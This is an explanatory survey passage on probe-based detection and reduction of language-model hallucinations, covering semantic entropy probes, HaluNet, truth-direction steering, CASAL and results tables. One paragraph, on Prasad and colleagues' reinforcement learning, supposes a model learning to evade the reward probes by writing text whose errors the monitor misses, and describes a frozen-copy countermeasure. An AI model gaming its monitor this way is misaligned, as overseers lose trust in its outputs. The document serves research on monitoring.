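Obeso and colleagues tested abstention on short factual questions. Their system stopped Llama 3.3 70B and replaced its answer with something like "I don't know" when any token's score passed a threshold. Without the monitor, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised accuracy on the remaining answers, but thresholds strict enough to meaningfully reduce false answers also blocked about half of the correct ones.

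After a warning, a system can also sample new answers and keep the one with the best detector score. This takes more compute than generating a single answer, but only when the detector gives a warning. It helps only if the detector can rank answers to the same question, which is harder than recognising a difficult question.

### Training on uncertainty

Web-checked labels are expensive. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents an earlier method that works without labels for which answers are right. For each training question, the researchers have the model write one answer and save a hidden state. They then sample ten more answers and compute their semantic entropy. They train a linear probe to predict from the saved state whether this entropy is high or low. Only training requires the extra samples, so the method avoids a five- to tenfold increase in computation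 for every later answer.

The researchers choose the boundary between high and low entropy that keeps the values within each group closest together, measured by their total squared distance from the group averages. For entropies of 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2.0, a boundary between 0.2 and 1.8 gives a total of 0.04, while splitting off only the 0 gives 1.95.

The probe can read the hidden state near the end of the answer, or at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. It predicted semantic entropy only slightly less accurately from the end of the question, so a system could redirect a question with high predicted uncertainty without generating an answer. The researchers also gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer along with each trivia question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates of uncertainty fell too, although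 it had not been trained with such passages.

Kossen and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on whether answers were correct. On familiar tasks, the two types of probe detected wrong answers about equally well. On new tasks, the entropy probes had a higher AUROC, by 0.08 to 0.11 for short answers and 0.02 to 0.06 for full sentences. One likely reason is that a correctness probe can learn which subjects the model finds hard in the training set, which helps little on other tasks. The entropy probes still did worse than computing semantic entropy from ten sampled answers. They also share a weakness of semantic entropy, which stays low when a model repeats the same misconception every time.

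### Combining hidden states with output probabilities

A single answer provides both hidden states and token probabilities, so a detector can use both. *HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines three signals: the log-probability of each token the model wrote, the entropy of each next-token prediction, and the hidden states from one middle layer. It averages the first two over the answer and summarises the hidden states with a small convolutional network, which looks for patterns in neighbouring tokens. It then weights the three summaries differently for each answer and outputs a single risk score.

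The model that wrote the answers also produces the training labels. Given the reference answer, it judges each of its own answers three times, and the majority judgment becomes the label. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on two question sets, with a background passage in the prompt. The times include both generation and scoring. SelfCheckGPT checks for disagreement between the answer and other sampled answers.

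| Method | AUROC, SQuAD | AUROC, TriviaQA | Seconds per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.620 | 0.735 | 773 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.772 | 0.779 | 847 |
| P(True) | 0.673 | 0.774 | 112 |
| Logistic regression on HaluNet's signals | 0.748 | 0.854 | 99 |
| HaluNet | 0.839 | 0.893 | 98 |

Scoring took 0.12 of HaluNet's 98 seconds. HaluNet and logistic regression use the same signals and labels, so HaluNet's lead must come from how it processes the signals. The main comparison doesn't include a trained detector that uses only token probabilities and entropy, so it can't show how much the hidden states contribute.

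On TriviaQA, about 10% of the answers were wrong. Among the fifth that HaluNet rated riskiest, about 39% were wrong, which is 3.86 times the overall rate, and that fifth contained about 77% of all the errors. In a separate test on 300 answers labelled by people, 96.5% of the riskiest fifth were wrong, but that figure is higher partly because about 47% of all the answers in that test were wrong.

### Adding "True" or "False"

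A probe trained on right and wrong answers can learn cues such as the answers' length or style, and then fail on a new set of questions. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe reads the hidden state at the added word and predicts whether that word correctly labels the answer.

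| Answer | Added word | Does the word fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | Yes |
| Right | False | No |
| Wrong | True | No |
| Wrong | False | Yes |

Every type of answer appears equally often with each added word. Even if wrong answers tend to be long, half of the long answers have a fitting word and half don't, so length alone doesn't predict whether the word fits. The added word alone doesn't predict this either.

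The researchers trained small non-linear networks on TriviaQA answers from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and tested them on two other question sets without retraining. The ordinary probes in the table are similar networks that read the end of the answer and predict directly whether it is right.

| Model | HaluEval, four-class | HaluEval, ordinary | PopQA, four-class | PopQA, ordinary |
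|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The four-class probes had the higher AUROC in five of the six comparisons, although 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA is still weak. PopQA asks about obscure subjects, and the models often asked for clarification instead of answering. Those replies were labelled as wrong, which may have distorted the scores.

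It is less clear that balancing the labels caused the improvement. A non-linear probe can still use length by combining it with the added word. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe that accepts "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones is right 70% of the time without any information about truth. The probe's position also changed, and the word "True" may prompt the model to assess the preceding answer, much as P(True) does. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to compare the two kinds of label at the same token.

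They also conclude that no single direction fully captures correctness, because non-linear probes beat linear ones in most tests. This advantage may be partly due to the labels. Even if a hidden state marks right answers along one direction and the word "True" along another, no weighted sum can show whether the two match. A linear probe therefore succeeds only if the model has already computed the match, which a non-linear probe can do itself.

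### Hard problems and wrong programs

Code is a good test for detectors because running a program shows whether it works. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write several programs for each problem and then answer whether each one was correct. It compared linear probes, trained on the hidden states just before the answer, with the probability of "Yes". The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether a program passes its tests, first in the programming language the probes were trained on and then in another.

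| Model | Signal | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probability of "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probability of "Yes" | 0.696 | 0.691 |

The probes lose much of their lead over output probability in a new programming language, and for gpt-oss they lose almost all of it. Output probability detects errors about as well as before. A developer who trains a probe on Python and uses it on Java may therefore gain little over output probability, which needs no labelled programs.

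Campos and colleagues also found that most of the signal reflects the problem rather than the program. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe used before the model had written any code scored 0.891 in the training language, and a probe at the last token of the finished code scored 0.895. When the researchers compared only programs for the same problem, the first probe fell to 0.514, close to chance, and the second to 0.620. In a new language, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64 on this comparison. Such detectors can help decide which problems need extra testing, but they are poor at choosing the best of several programs.

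Probes were less reliable at predicting whether the model's verdict on a program is right. On Qwen3-Coder, the AUROC of a probe trained on competition problems fell from 0.70 to 0.48 when it was tested on practical programming tasks.

The researchers tried to make this kind of prediction more robust by looking for the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. They copied part of the hidden state from the model's run on one program into its run on another, and searched for six directions that transferred the first program's verdict. On Qwen3-Coder, a probe restricted to those directions reached 0.728 in new languages, compared with 0.668 for the ordinary probe and 0.643 for the probability of the verdict. Six randomly chosen directions did no better than the ordinary probe, so the improvement depended on which directions were used. The method did not help reliably on gpt-oss, where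 at some layers the directions controlled the verdict almost perfectly but were of little use for predicting whether it was right.

### Steering the answer towards truth

If a direction marks truth, adding it while the model writes might prevent errors instead of only flagging them. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried this on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. They worked with attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. They trained a probe on every head, kept the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate, and changed each one's output *o* at every token of the answer:

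*o*′ = *o* + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction from false to true answers, σ is how much the head's outputs normally vary along it, and α sets the strength. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that always replied "I have no comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness alone.

Alpaca's score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, and that of Vicuna, another instruction-tuned model, rose from 51.5% to 74.0%. Vicuna's share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, which implies that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. The choice of direction mattered for the base model LLaMA-7B, where a random direction raised the score by less than one percentage point and the truth direction raised it by about 12. When both methods used 5% of the questions, adding examples of truthful answers to the prompt worked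 better than steering (49.5% against 43.5%). On three other question sets, steering raised multiple-choice accuracy by only 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points.

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports a newer method that improved the same kind of score by about 17% for Llama-3-8B while keeping more than 96% of its answers informative. The test was again TruthfulQA, where an answer can often count as truthful just by avoiding a myth.

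In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to correct wrong answers to trivia questions by steering seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. They added the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers, at six strengths, but this corrected none of the wrong answers. They steered at only one layer and only once, just before the answer began, so the test doesn't rule out stronger methods. A more basic reason to expect steering to fail is that a direction shared by all true statements doesn't contain the specific name or fact a trivia question requires. It can make a model more cautious without giving it the answer.

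### Training with the signal

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, train the model to decline questions it doesn't know the answer to, so that it needs no steering during use. They sample ten answers to each question and call the question known if at least seven are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong. They then retrain part of one layer to move its output for unknown questions towards a state in which the model declines to answer, and its output for known questions in the opposite direction. The share of unknown questions that the model tried to answer fell by about 30 to 40%.

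As a side effect, accuracy on known PopQA questions fell from 91% to 85%, while on TriviaQA it stayed at about 95%. Because the researchers take the hidden state at the end of the question, the direction reflects whether the model is likely to know the answer, not whether a particular answer is true.

Prasad and colleagues use one probe on Gemma 3 12B's answers to find each factual claim, and another to estimate the chance that the model invented it. When that estimate is high, they separately prompt the model to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes score the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for high scores.

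A model trained this way could learn to evade the probes instead of fixing its errors. To make that harder, the researchers calculate the reward from the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model can't raise it by changing its own hidden states. It could still learn to write text whose errors the probes miss when the frozen copy processes it. As a check, Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web for evidence about the claims and found 58% fewer invented claims in the complete system's output. Gemini had also produced the probes' training labels, so it could share some of the probes' mistakes.

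Most of the improvement depended on running the monitor during use. Training reduced invented claims in the model's ordinary writing by only 10 percentage points. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections and retractions as the model wrote its answer, which apparently made it more careful in the rest of the text. The remaining 13 came from resolving the flagged claims. The monitor missed 44% of the invented claims, and the model corrected or properly retracted only 58% of those the monitor caught.

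The side effects were modest. The average number of claims per answer fell from 63.6 to 59.1 when the system inserted corrections, and accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, while most other benchmark scores barely changed. In rare cases, repeated corrections made the text degenerate. Calculating rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

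### Use in products

Some companies already run probes in their products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) thanks a Google team in its acknowledgements for adding probes to production versions of Gemini, and Campos and colleagues say that developers use probes as a first stage of monitoring. Probes have many uses there besides checking truth, such as spotting conversations in which a mistake would be especially harmful. There seems to be no public account of a company using a probe to flag false statements for users, though companies don't always disclose such details. Obeso and colleagues consider their detector too unreliable for production because it misses errors and would suppress correct answers.
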